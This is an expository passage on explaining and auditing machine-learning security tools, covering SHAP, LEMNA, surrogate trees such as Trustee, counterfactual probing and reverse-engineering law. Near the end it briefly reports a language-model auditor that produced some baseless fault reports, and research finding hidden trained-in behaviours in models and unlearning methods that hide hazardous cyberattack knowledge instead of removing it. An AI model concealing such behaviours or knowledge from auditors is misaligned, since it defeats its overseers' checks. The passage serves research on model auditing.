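Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive way to divide a model's score among its inputs that meets three requirements. The shares must account for the whole score, absent inputs must get nothing, and an input's share must not shrink if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. These requirements make the division fair in a sense, but they don't guarantee that a person can use it to predict what the model would do in another case.

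### The same explanation for two different models

Consider another tool, Model 2, with different scores for A alone and B alone.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither input | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score with A (unfamiliar address) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Score with B (failed logins) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Score with both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| SHAP value of A | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| SHAP value of B | 0.45 | 0.45 |

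Both tools score this incident 0.90 and produce the same bar chart. Suppose each raises an alert at 0.50, and the analyst discovers that the address belongs to a new branch office. The analyst might reasonably subtract A's share from the score, get 0.55, and conclude that the failed logins justify the alert on their own. That conclusion is correct for Model 2 but wrong for Model 1, where the score without A is 0.40, too low to raise an alert.

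The two models differ because A and B reinforce each other in Model 1. Together they add 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits this extra amount equally between them. In Model 2, the separate effects simply add up. Models with identical attributions can therefore behave differently, and one can raise an alert when the other does not.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) offered a partial remedy, SHAP interaction values, which report the joint effect of each pair of inputs separately. The joint effect of A and B is 0.30 in Model 1 and zero in Model 2, so these values distinguish the models. But a model with 67 inputs, the number of numerical measures in Microsoft's Guided Response, has 2,211 pairs, and the method still merges effects that involve three or more inputs into the figures for pairs. An analyst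 with one specific question could more easily change the address to a familiar one and query the model again.

### TreeSHAP and LEMNA

The SHAP formula requires a score for every possible set of inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of sets. With 67 inputs, there are about 150 billion billion sets. General-purpose versions therefore sample some of the sets and estimate the rest. One of them, Kernel SHAP, runs a weighted regression like LIME's, with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

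TreeSHAP, also from Lundberg and colleagues, avoids sampling for models built from decision trees. At each split, a tree sends a case down one of two branches. If the split depends on an absent input, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. It tracks all the sets of inputs in a single pass through the tree. Lundberg and colleagues could explain one verdict from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds. Because TreeSHAP uses no random sampling, repeated runs give the same answer.

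TreeSHAP suits security products well, since both EPSS and Guided Response use decision trees. But it requires access to the trees, so in practice the vendor has to run it. It would also give the wrong explanation for Guided Response, because it would divide the score among the forest's compressed combinations of inputs instead of the original inputs.

*LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) adapts LIME to security data such as program code. A single byte in a program often means little without its neighbours, and a detector's output may change too abruptly for one straight line to fit. Like LIME, LEMNA varies the input and queries the detector, but it fits a different kind of model to the outputs.

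Its first change is a limit on how much the coefficients of neighbouring inputs can differ:

Σ |*β*(*j*) − *β*(*j* − 1)| ≤ *S*,

where *β*(*j*) is the coefficient of the *j*th input and *S* is now a number that the user chooses. A small *S* makes LEMNA highlight runs of neighbouring bytes, while a large *S* lets it treat inputs separately. The second change is to fit a weighted mixture of several linear models. LEMNA then takes its explanation from whichever of them best fits the model's behaviour around the case.

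Guo and colleagues applied LEMNA to a neural network that finds where functions begin in a compiled program. For several correct detections, LEMNA highlighted instructions that reverse engineers already treat as signs of a new function, such as the padding that compilers insert just before one. This suggests that the network learned a pattern that holds beyond its training data.

### What an absent input is

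These methods all need a baseline, a value to substitute for an absent input. A familiar address is an obvious baseline for the address, but the right one for the data transfer is much less clear. Suppose the employee's machine sent 45 gigabytes, the average machine in the company sends one, and this employee backs up about 40 every Friday. The transfer may account for most of the score if the baseline is the company average, but almost none of it if the baseline is the employee's usual Friday. Each attribution is correct for its own baseline, so an analyst can't interpret the bar without knowing which baseline was used.

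Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many failures of attribution methods to unstated choices like this one. They propose a ten-item checklist of what researchers should report alongside their attributions.

When inputs are correlated, analysts must also choose how to fill in absent ones. Suppose the tool also receives the country of each login, unfamiliar addresses have always been foreign and familiar ones domestic, and the country has no effect on the model's output. One option is to draw the absent input's value at random from other incidents. This correctly gives the country a share of zero, but it requires running the model on familiar addresses in foreign countries, and no such login has ever occurred.

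The alternative is to draw only values that are consistent with the inputs present. This keeps every query realistic, but it gives the country half of the address's credit, because knowing the country is as good as knowing the address. Sarpong and Commey explain that the two approaches agree in general only if the inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using this second approach, but several of their approximations assume independence and so use the first.

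Many inputs in security data constrain one another, so switching inputs off at random can produce a third login attempt without a second, or a program that reads a file it never opened. The model's training data contained no such cases, so its scores for them may be close to arbitrary, but the attribution still includes them with all the other scores.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

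Suppose a tool scores incidents on transfer size alone, giving 0.10 to ordinary transfers of less than a gigabyte and 0.90 to an employee's 45-gigabyte transfer. If the ordinary transfers are the baseline, SHAP attributes the 0.80 difference to transfer size. The result is the same whether the score jumps at 2 gigabytes or at 44, so the attribution can't show whether the employee's usual 40-gigabyte backup would also raise an alert.

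Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the score and the average baseline score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that moves from the baseline to the actual case in small steps and adds up how much each input changes the output along the way.

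The theorem concerns a person who wants to know how the score changes as one input moves within some range around its present value. The person has two candidate behaviours in mind, for example that the score rises with the input or that it falls. Let the specificity be the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour and the sensitivity the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model with that behaviour. For any rule that uses only the attributions,

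specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves this limit, with 0.5 for both, so the attributions cannot guarantee anything better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this by showing that for any attribution and any behaviour within the range, some model has both. They change how the model behaves further from the case, which alters the attribution but not the behaviour near the case.

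The result assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range in question and that the class of possible models includes functions made of straight-line pieces, such as ordinary neural networks. The theorem as stated doesn't cover decision trees, because their scores move in steps, but trees have the same weakness, since the transfer example needs only a tree with a single split. The proof covers continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values, which excludes yes-or-no inputs such as A, so the two-model example is a separate illustration and not a case of the theorem.

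The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that attributions mislead on most of the models people train, or that they are useless when combined with other knowledge of the model. If the model is known to be linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. For very small changes to the inputs, the gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each input) is reliable. SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what a person can infer from SHAP's results. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

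Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and the gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on images. None of the datasets concerned security, and the networks trained on tabular data were small.

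They recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. In one of their examples, detecting a small sensitivity to any of ten inputs with over 90% reliability takes roughly 20,000 queries. But a SOC's question is often much narrower, such as whether an alert would have appeared if the address had been familiar, and one query answers that.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

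Researchers have no list of a neural network's true reasons to check an explanation against, so they test explanations indirectly. In the most common test, deletion, they remove inputs one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and track the model's score. If the explanation picked out the inputs that mattered, the score should fall quickly. A related test removes random groups of inputs and measures the correlation between the total share of the score that the explanation assigns to each group and the change in the score when that group is removed.

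Deletion can miss an input's influence when another input can substitute for it. Suppose a model gives 0.90 if either A or B is present and 0.10 otherwise. When both are present, SHAP reasonably gives each a share of 0.40, but deleting either one leaves the score at 0.90. Deletion also creates the same kind of unrealistic cases as LIME and SHAP, so a drop in the score may partly reflect how unusual the remaining input is.

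Other tests assess whether a person could use the explanation. Stability measures how consistently repeated runs, or very similar cases, give the same explanation. Sparsity measures how much an explanation concentrates on a few inputs, which matters because no analyst will read 2,000 of them. Neither is evidence of faithfulness, since a program that always gave the unfamiliar address as the reason would be perfectly stable and sparse.

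### Results on security models

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues ran these tests on four neural networks in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019). Two detected malicious Android apps, one detected malicious PDF files and one looked for vulnerabilities in source code. The networks had only four to six layers, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives averages over the four networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the units at each layer.

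| Method | Access needed | Score remaining during deletion (lower is better) | Overlap of top inputs between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Internals | 0.431 | 1.000 |
| LRP | Internals | 0.454 | 1.000 |
| LIME | Queries only | 0.582 | 0.353 |
| Gradient | Internals | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | Queries only | 0.702 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | Queries only | 0.823 | 0.279 |

A customer who can only send queries can use LIME, LEMNA or SHAP, but their explanations are unstable. When Warnecke and colleagues used these methods to explain the same verdict again, about two thirds or more of the top inputs changed. Random sampling causes these changes, so more samples should help. LIME and LEMNA had 500 variations per case, which is very few for an app with thousands of inputs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also found several sources of uncertainty in LIME's procedure. A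 customer can check for this problem by running the explanation twice.

Guo and colleagues, who invented LEMNA, found that it described their detectors much more accurately than existing methods. But when Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt the same kind of PDF detector, LIME did better than LEMNA on the deletion test. Warnecke's team wrote their own version of LEMNA and used a different measure, so it is hard to say which result is more representative.

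Verdicts of "harmless" were especially hard to explain. Methods that rely on queries need some of their variations to change the verdict, because the regression can't estimate each input's influence if every verdict is the same. Removing inputs often made a malicious app look harmless but rarely made a harmless app look malicious. For one of the Android detectors, Warnecke and colleagues estimated that more than 65% of the dataset would get unusable explanations. For one harmless app, SHAP gave every input a share of zero. This matters for proposals to dismiss alerts, which already get the least scrutiny in a SOC.

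The methods also gave conflicting results. For the vulnerability detector, each of the six produced a different top ten. One code sample filled a buffer with 100 characters and copied it into a space meant for 50. Integrated Gradients highlighted the instruction that filled the buffer, while LIME highlighted the copying and scored the filling as evidence against a vulnerability.

Even the right highlights could mislead a reader. The detector received the code with its numbers replaced by placeholders, so an analyst who saw the two sizes highlighted might assume that it had compared 50 with 100, when it had seen neither number. The detector also gave weight to semicolons and brackets, which mean nothing to someone looking for a security flaw.

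More recently, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues used data from a working SOC in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (2025). They trained a neural network on 20,000 groups of alerts from Tallinn University of Technology, half of them important and half irrelevant. The network classified more than 99% of the test cases correctly. They then explained 2,000 of its verdicts with LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity for a reference input.

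On the correlation test, where 1 is perfect, DeepLIFT scored 0.76, LIME 0.42, SHAP 0.40 and Integrated Gradients 0.18. Integrated Gradients had done best in the earlier study. Its low score beside DeepLIFT's is surprising, because the two methods are so closely related that Warnecke and colleagues left DeepLIFT out of that study. The two studies used different networks, data and measures, and the choice of baseline may explain part of the gap. The method that wins a published comparison may therefore not be the best one for a security team's own model.

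In Kalakoti and colleagues' SHAP example, the explanation starts from a baseline average score of about 0.02. An average over equal numbers of important and irrelevant alerts should be near 0.5, so the comparison group presumably consisted almost entirely of irrelevant ones.

Kalakoti and colleagues also asked the university's analysts to name the five inputs that best indicate an alert's importance, and checked whether the explanations ranked them highly. On average, DeepLIFT placed about 3.4 of the five in its own top five, and Integrated Gradients about 1.7. The researchers treat this agreement as a sign of reliability, but it doesn't test faithfulness. If the network had learned to rely on irrelevant inputs, a faithful explanation would disagree with the analysts and reveal the problem.

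Three of those five inputs came from another algorithm, which had already grouped the alerts by similarity. An attribution to one of these three inputs shows whether the alert resembled earlier alerts, but the analyst still has to find out in what respect.

Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025), in *PROVEX*, explain alerts from a detector that links a machine's processes, files and network connections into a graph. The detector tries to predict the type of each new event and treats large errors as suspicious. Their software searches for a small set of events that is enough to reproduce an alert's high score. They found that slightly different starting points for the search could lead to different sets, especially where the logs recorded the same activity in several ways. For example, either the creation of a process or its next file read might account for the alert.

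Dhanuka and Rastogi had the software estimate how important each event is across many plausible explanations, which makes the ranking steadier. The software does not yet report the remaining uncertainty, so an analyst can't tell a firm explanation from a tentative one. They demonstrated the system on one recorded attack from 2018, where it took three to five seconds per event, and left the analysts' dashboard for future work.

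### Readable models or explained ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks explaining opaque models is the wrong approach where mistakes are serious. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argued that an explanation can't match an opaque model in every case, because it would then be equivalent to the model and could replace it. If the explanation matches in 90% of cases, the user can't tell whether the current case is one of the other 10%. Rudin also disputed the assumption that opaque models are more accurate. With structured data and meaningful inputs, a carefully built readable model is often about as accurate.

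Incident triage fits that description fairly well, since failed logins and unfamiliar addresses are meaningful inputs, but raw program code does not. One of the Android detectors that Warnecke and colleagues tested takes in sequences of up to about 520,000 instructions, and a short list of rules probably could not replace it.

Their PDF detector falls in between. Its attributions pointed mainly to JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones. The dataset has equal numbers of each, so the one-line rule "malicious if it contains JavaScript" would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the network. The rule would therefore make about 15 times as many mistakes, though a readable model with a dozen well-chosen rules might close much of the gap.

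The best defence of attributions is that they help developers find faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94% accurate. LIME showed that it relied on words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier would probably have failed on messages from other sources.

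Warnecke and colleagues found similar faults in security datasets. One Android detector treated an app as harmless partly because it used a touchscreen and connected to the internet, which malicious apps do too. A PDF detector gave weight to the number of US letter-sized pages. The attributions were also somewhat reassuring, since the Android detector flagged apps that asked for permission to send text messages, a common way for malware to run up charges on a victim's phone.

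An unreliable explanation can still be good enough for debugging a classifier because the developer can test it. If LIME points to the word "Posting", the developer can remove the headers, retrain the classifier and measure the difference, and a false lead wastes an afternoon. An analyst deciding whether to isolate a machine has a few minutes and usually can't retrain anything. A model's owner can also make such explanations misleading, so a vendor's bar chart of input importance is not independent evidence about its product.

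Rudin's argument is therefore stronger for the people who act on individual alerts than for the people who build the detectors. But a SOC that buys a finished product can rarely choose between a readable model and an opaque one. It could more realistically ask the vendor for the baseline behind each chart, a measure of how much the explanation varies between runs, and a way to change one input and see the new score.

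## Reconstructing a tool's behaviour from its answers

If a vendor lets customers change inputs and see the new scores, a customer who can send thousands of inputs can train a substitute model, which is a simpler, readable model that copies the tool's answers. LIME fits a substitute around a single incident, while a global substitute is meant to copy the tool's behaviour on every event the tool is likely to receive.

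### Building a substitute model

The substitute is usually a small decision tree, because a person can read one as a set of rules. The customer collects inputs, such as last month's logins. Real logs contain few unusual events, so Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, generated new inputs as well. The customer then sends each input to the tool and records the answer. The customer doesn't need to know which logins were really attacks, because the aim is to copy the tool, including its mistakes.

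Suppose the customer sends 1,000 logins and the tool flags 200. The training algorithm tries many yes-or-no questions about the logins and keeps the one that best separates the flagged logins from the rest. One common formula, 2*q*(1 − *q*), measures how mixed a group is, where *q* is the share of the group that the tool flagged. The result is 0 if the tool flagged all or none of the group, and 0.5 if it flagged exactly half. To compare questions, the algorithm averages this measure over the two groups each question creates, weighted by group size.

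| Question | Flagged among "yes" | Flagged among "no" | Average mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all logins together) | | | 0.32 |
| Is the address unfamiliar? | 190 of 250 | 10 of 750 | 0.11 |
| Were there two or more failed logins? | 160 of 400 | 40 of 600 | 0.27 |

The address question produces the purer groups, so the algorithm puts it at the top of the tree. The algorithm then looks for the best question within each group and continues until the tree reaches a size limit.

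Next, the customer measures fidelity, the share of cases in which the substitute and the tool give the same answer. If the tree stops after the address question and flags every unfamiliar address, it disagrees with the tool on 60 logins from unfamiliar addresses and 10 from familiar ones, so its fidelity is 93%. The customer should measure fidelity on new logins, because a large tree can memorise the ones it was trained on.

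Finally, the customer reads the tree. Each path from top to bottom is a rule, and *ReasonX* (2026), a method for reasoning over such trees, uses a separate fidelity for each rule. In this example, fidelity is 76% for unfamiliar addresses and nearly 99% for familiar ones. An analyst with an alert about an unfamiliar address should use the 76% figure, because the overall 93% comes mostly from logins at familiar addresses, which were not a concern.

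### Why high fidelity can mislead

The problem gets worse when alerts are rare. Suppose a tool raises alerts on 100 of 10,000 events, and a customer compares two substitutes.

| | Substitute 1 | Substitute 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's alerts that it reproduces | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Alerts that it adds | 0 | 80 |
| Overall fidelity | 99% | 99% |
| Fidelity on events the tool flagged | 0% | 80% |
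| Fidelity on events the tool passed | 100% | 99.2% |

Substitute 1 has the same overall fidelity as Substitute 2, even though it never raises an alert and so explains none of the tool's alerts. Calculating fidelity separately for alerts and non-alerts solves this problem. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this approach, which comes from earlier work on imbalanced data.

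High fidelity also doesn't show that the tool is right, because a substitute can copy the tool's mistakes. Even a close copy of a good model can lose the accuracy that made the model useful. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear substitutes to neural networks that predict quantities. Some substitutes had high fidelity but predicted the real data worse than linear models trained directly on it. The few cases where a substitute and a tool disagree may be the ones that justified buying the more complicated tool.

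### The Trustee study

In *AI/ML for Network Security: The Emperor has no Clothes*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) make the best case for reverse-engineering security models. They built Trustee, software that extracts a decision tree from any model it can query.

Trustee starts with the detector's training data and replaces the labels with the detector's answers. It trains a decision tree on a random sample, typically 30% of the data, finds cases where the tree and the detector disagree, and adds extra copies of them to the data so that later trees give them more weight. After about 50 rounds, it takes the tree that matches the detector most closely and cuts it down to the few branches that cover the most cases. It runs this whole process about ten times and keeps the tree that agrees most often with the others. This selection matters because, in 50 single runs by Jacobs and colleagues,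 a few of the trees agreed with the rest on only about 80% of cases.

For classifiers, they measured fidelity with the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the tree's alerts that the detector also raised and *R* is the share of the detector's alerts that the tree reproduced. Substitute 1 would score zero on alerts.

Researchers applied Trustee to seven published models and found faults, or signs of them, in every one. One model distinguished traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. Its creators had reported precision and recall of about 99.9%. Trustee reduced it to a decision tree with three questions about three of the 784 bytes the model received, and the tree matched the model on every test case.

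Those bytes differed because of a missing header, not because of VPN use. The recordings of ordinary traffic always contained an Ethernet header, which holds hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked one, so the data that would have followed it appeared earlier. As a result, byte 49 was a protocol number in most VPN recordings but part of a network card's address in the ordinary ones.

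Jacobs and colleagues then altered the three bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble ordinary traffic. The tree predicted that the model would misclassify all of them, but the model's accuracy did not change. Accuracy fell to roughly that of a coin toss only when they altered the first 128 bytes. The tree had correctly revealed a flaw in the data, but it had not identified the bytes the model relied on. The model had many interchangeable shortcuts, and the tree could match the model's answers using only one of them.

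Researchers trained another model to detect Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into revealing the contents of its memory. The training data came from CIC-IDS-2017, a popular public dataset of staged attacks. The full tree had 899 nodes, far too many to read. A version with three branches identified Heartbleed using only the size of the server's largest response. When the team removed that input, the next tree used the total time between the server's packets. Both values were extreme because the staged attacker never closed the connection.

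The team staged 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after stealing the data, and the model missed all of them. This confirmed that the model was fragile, but it also contradicted the small tree, whose rule would have caught the new attacks because they drew responses about as large as before.

The detector nPrintML takes in 4,480 bits from packet headers. Its tree relied on the time-to-live field, a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through and whose starting value depends on the operating system. In the CIC-IDS-2017 dataset, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the counter could be used to tell them apart. Removing the field didn't help much, because the model still had an F1 score of 0.990 when retrained on a single remaining header field. On traffic from the researchers' own campus, however, it recognised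 none of 1,344 attempts to overwhelm a server. Another detector, Suricata, had supplied the campus labels, so some may be wrong, but labelling errors could hardly explain why the model missed all of the attempts.

The paper also examines Kitsune, an anomaly detector tested on a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. A three-branch tree reproduced Kitsune's scores with a fidelity of 0.94 using only the volume of packets. When the team spaced out the attack's packets, the scores fell into the range of harmless traffic.

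In these cases, models with excellent accuracy figures had serious faults, and small trees helped the researchers find them. Proving the faults took altered recordings, new attacks and traffic from another network. The team also had the training data and network experts with time to work out what byte 49 was, which a SOC usually lacks. They chose models with public code and data, so finding faults in all seven doesn't show how common such faults are. As Jacobs and colleagues point out, one confirmed bias is enough to show that a model can't be trusted, but finding none doesn't show that it can, so a sensible-looking tree isn't enough to clear a model.

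### Later work on auditing through queries

*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes using Trustee to repair a dataset. The first trees suggested a time-to-live shortcut, so the researchers collected new data. The next trees revealed a different shortcut, so the researchers collected the data again. The resulting models appeared free of shortcuts, but the researchers could not rule out other biases. *One task to rule them all* (2025), a study of how well traffic classifiers generalise, cites the Trustee group's experience as evidence that shortcut-free data is hard to collect.

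Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, argue that Trustee's findings depend too much on the chosen model and explanation method. Their software, BiasSeeker, examines the dataset instead of a model. It measures how much each packet field reveals about the correct label, corrects for chance, and passes the most revealing fields to an expert, who judges whether they have a legitimate connection to the label. They applied it to 19 public datasets. BiasSeeker is a good check before training, but it can't establish which fields a finished model uses. It also needs labelled training data, which a vendor's customer rarely has. Because it ranks fields one at a time, it can miss a shortcut that depends on a combination of fields.

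Language models can now do much of this investigation using queries alone. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict the outcomes of stroke patients and made 24 copies, each with one planted fault, such as underestimating the risk for a subgroup or reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited all 32 without knowing that any contained planted faults. It could send patient data and receive predictions, but couldn't see the models' weights or code. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, and a typical audit took 16 minutes.

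The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these described real effects that were too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports had no basis in the model. Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 faults, although they knew which kinds to look for when they wrote it. Such an auditor could help a SOC, provided that someone tests each reported problem on the tool before acting on it.

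The study used favourable conditions. The auditor received exact scores and definitions of all 25 inputs, and the underestimated subgroups each contained 6% to 13% of patients. A fault in a security tool might affect only one event in a million.

Language models can also agree for different reasons, as the tree and the model did in the VPN result. Researchers who can't inspect a closed model sometimes study an open one instead. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing one sentence at a time and recording how each model's confidence changed. For the median pair, one model's confidence accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of removing sentences on one model accounted for only 45% of the variation in the effects on the other. Nobody had trained these models to copy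 each other, so a substitute trained to copy a specific model might do better. Still, a SOC can't assume that an open model explains its vendor's closed one just because the two usually agree.

### Changing one fact at a time

Counterfactual probing can help a customer understand one recommendation without a substitute for the whole tool. It means changing facts about an incident until the verdict changes. Suppose the tool in the running example recommends isolation at a score of 0.50 or more, and the analyst can submit edited copies of the incident.

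| Change to the incident | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Isolate |
| Familiar address | 0.40 | Do nothing |
| No failed logins | 0.70 | Isolate |
| Transfer of 1 gigabyte instead of 45 | 0.85 | Isolate |
| No failed logins and a transfer of 1 gigabyte | 0.45 | Do nothing |

Changing the address alone reverses the verdict, and so does changing the logins and the transfer together. Changing only one of those two does not. An analyst who tried only single changes would have concluded that only the address mattered. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because a tool with 67 inputs has 47,905 sets of three.

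For an input with many possible values, the analyst can find the tipping point by repeatedly halving the range. Without the failed logins, the score crosses 0.50 somewhere between 1 and 45 gigabytes. Ten more queries would narrow that range to about 43 megabytes, assuming the score crosses 0.50 only once.

These facts about the tool don't establish whether there is an intruder. The employee in a hotel and the thief would get the same scores for every edited copy, so the probes can only suggest what to check first, in this case the address. The probes also reveal a weakness in the tool, because an intruder who connected through the employee's home computer might have a familiar address and could then take 45 gigabytes without triggering a recommendation.

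In the detector that Dhanuka and Rastogi studied, removing one link that their method ranked as critical nearly always brought the score below the alert threshold, while removing low-ranked links had little effect. One critical link was a web server starting a command shell. Security analysts would find that suspicious anyway, because web servers rarely need to start a shell and intruders often make them do it. The removal test showed that the detector used the link, but analysts rely on their own expertise to recognise it as evidence of an attack.

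### What 3,000 matching answers establish

Suppose a customer has worked out a rule that seems to describe the tool, tests it on 3,000 new events chosen at random, and finds that the tool follows the rule every time. If the rule actually fails on a share *e* of events, the probability of this result is

(1 − *e*)³⁰⁰⁰.

For *e* = 0.1%, that is about 5%. The customer can therefore be 95% confident that the rule fails on no more than about 0.1% of such events. This is the same 3/*n* limit as for a track record without mistakes. A large organisation may record ten million events a day, and 0.1% of those is 10,000.

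The failures may also be concentrated among the events that matter most. If one event in 10,000 belongs to an attack, 3,000 random events contain 0.3 attack events on average and have a 74% chance of containing none. A rule could describe the tool's treatment of harmless events perfectly, be wrong about every attack, and still pass the test. Showing that the rule fails on less than 1% of attack events would take about 300 attack events, and finding that many by random sampling would take roughly three million events.

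Replaying 300 recorded attack events takes much less work, but the limit then applies only to attacks like the recorded ones, and no one can randomly sample attacks that don't exist yet. The new Heartbleed attacks differed from the old ones only in closing a connection, yet that made a perfect record on the old attacks useless as a guide to the new ones. Random probes are also unlikely to find a narrow exception, such as a vendor's instruction to ignore a single trusted domain.

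The calculation assumes that the customer settled on the rule before choosing the 3,000 events. A customer who finds a mismatch and adjusts the rule needs a new sample to test it. The calculation also assumes that the tool stays the same throughout the test, which may be false for a commercial product.

### Practical and legal obstacles

Many tools use inputs that the customer never sees. In the running example, the vendor might also count how many of its other customers have reported the same address. When the analyst substitutes a familiar address, this hidden count changes too, and the analyst may conclude that unfamiliarity caused the high score when the real cause was other customers' reports.

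Outside data of this kind can also change from hour to hour, so the same incident may get a different score tomorrow. Vendors also update their models, sometimes without telling anyone. At 300 probes a day, a test with 3,000 probes takes ten days, and a model the vendor retrains weekly would change at least once in that time. As a precaution, the customer can resubmit a fixed set of events every day. If their scores change, the customer knows the model or the data has changed, but not which.

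Limits on the number of queries can make such a test even slower. Some tools don't accept edited incidents, so the customer has to stage the events on real machines. That is risky if the tool can act automatically, because it could respond to a convincing fake attack by disconnecting a server that people are using. A separate test environment is safer, but the tool may lack the history it normally uses.

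Software licences often forbid reverse engineering. The European Union's trade secrets directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943*, treats reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", although national law can limit such contracts. Article 3 permits people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available, or one that they lawfully possess and have no valid legal duty not to investigate.

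This wording suits a program installed on the customer's own machines. It is less clear how it applies to a model on the vendor's servers, which the customer can query but doesn't possess. Contracts can also restrict what customers do with their findings. EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets* explains that using or disclosing a trade secret in breach of a contractual duty is unlawful, except to reveal misconduct in the public interest. Dubey (2026), in a thesis comparing Germany, France and Italy, argues that the directive sets only a minimum standard and that national procedures still differ. A SOC that wants to probe a tool would do best to negotiate the right to test it before signing the contract.

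Vendors have a legitimate reason to resist giving detailed answers, because these also help attackers. An exact score helps an attacker more than a verdict does, since it shows whether each small change made an attack less noticeable, even when the verdict stays the same. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered an antivirus product from Cylance and found that its model strongly favoured files resembling a particular video game. By adding text from the game to malicious files, they got most of the files they tested past the product.

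Cylance's customers also benefited from that discovery, because the company could then fix the problem. Attackers can buy security products too, so withholding details from honest customers mainly delays attackers. A reasonable compromise is to give identified customers detailed answers through a test service that limits and records their queries.

### What access to the model itself would add

An engineer with access to the model can avoid some of these limits. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to convert any forest of decision trees into a single tree that gives the same answer for every possible input. This solves the sampling problem because the single tree includes even the rarest exceptions, but the tree may have too many branches to read. Even checking whether a given tree is equivalent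 to a forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Neural networks are harder to interpret. They consist of simple units called neurons, and many researchers have believed that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) disputes this. In preliminary audits of an open language model, Cammarata's team at the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

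In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John, so anyone relying on it would have missed this effect.

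Even if most neurons are readable, a decision that involves many thousands of them may not be. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of one) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

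Researchers can also find patterns that mean nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show the fish responding to photographs of people.

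None of these studies examined a commercial security product. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, came closest. In open models, they found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had introduced. Most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks from models seemed to hide it instead.

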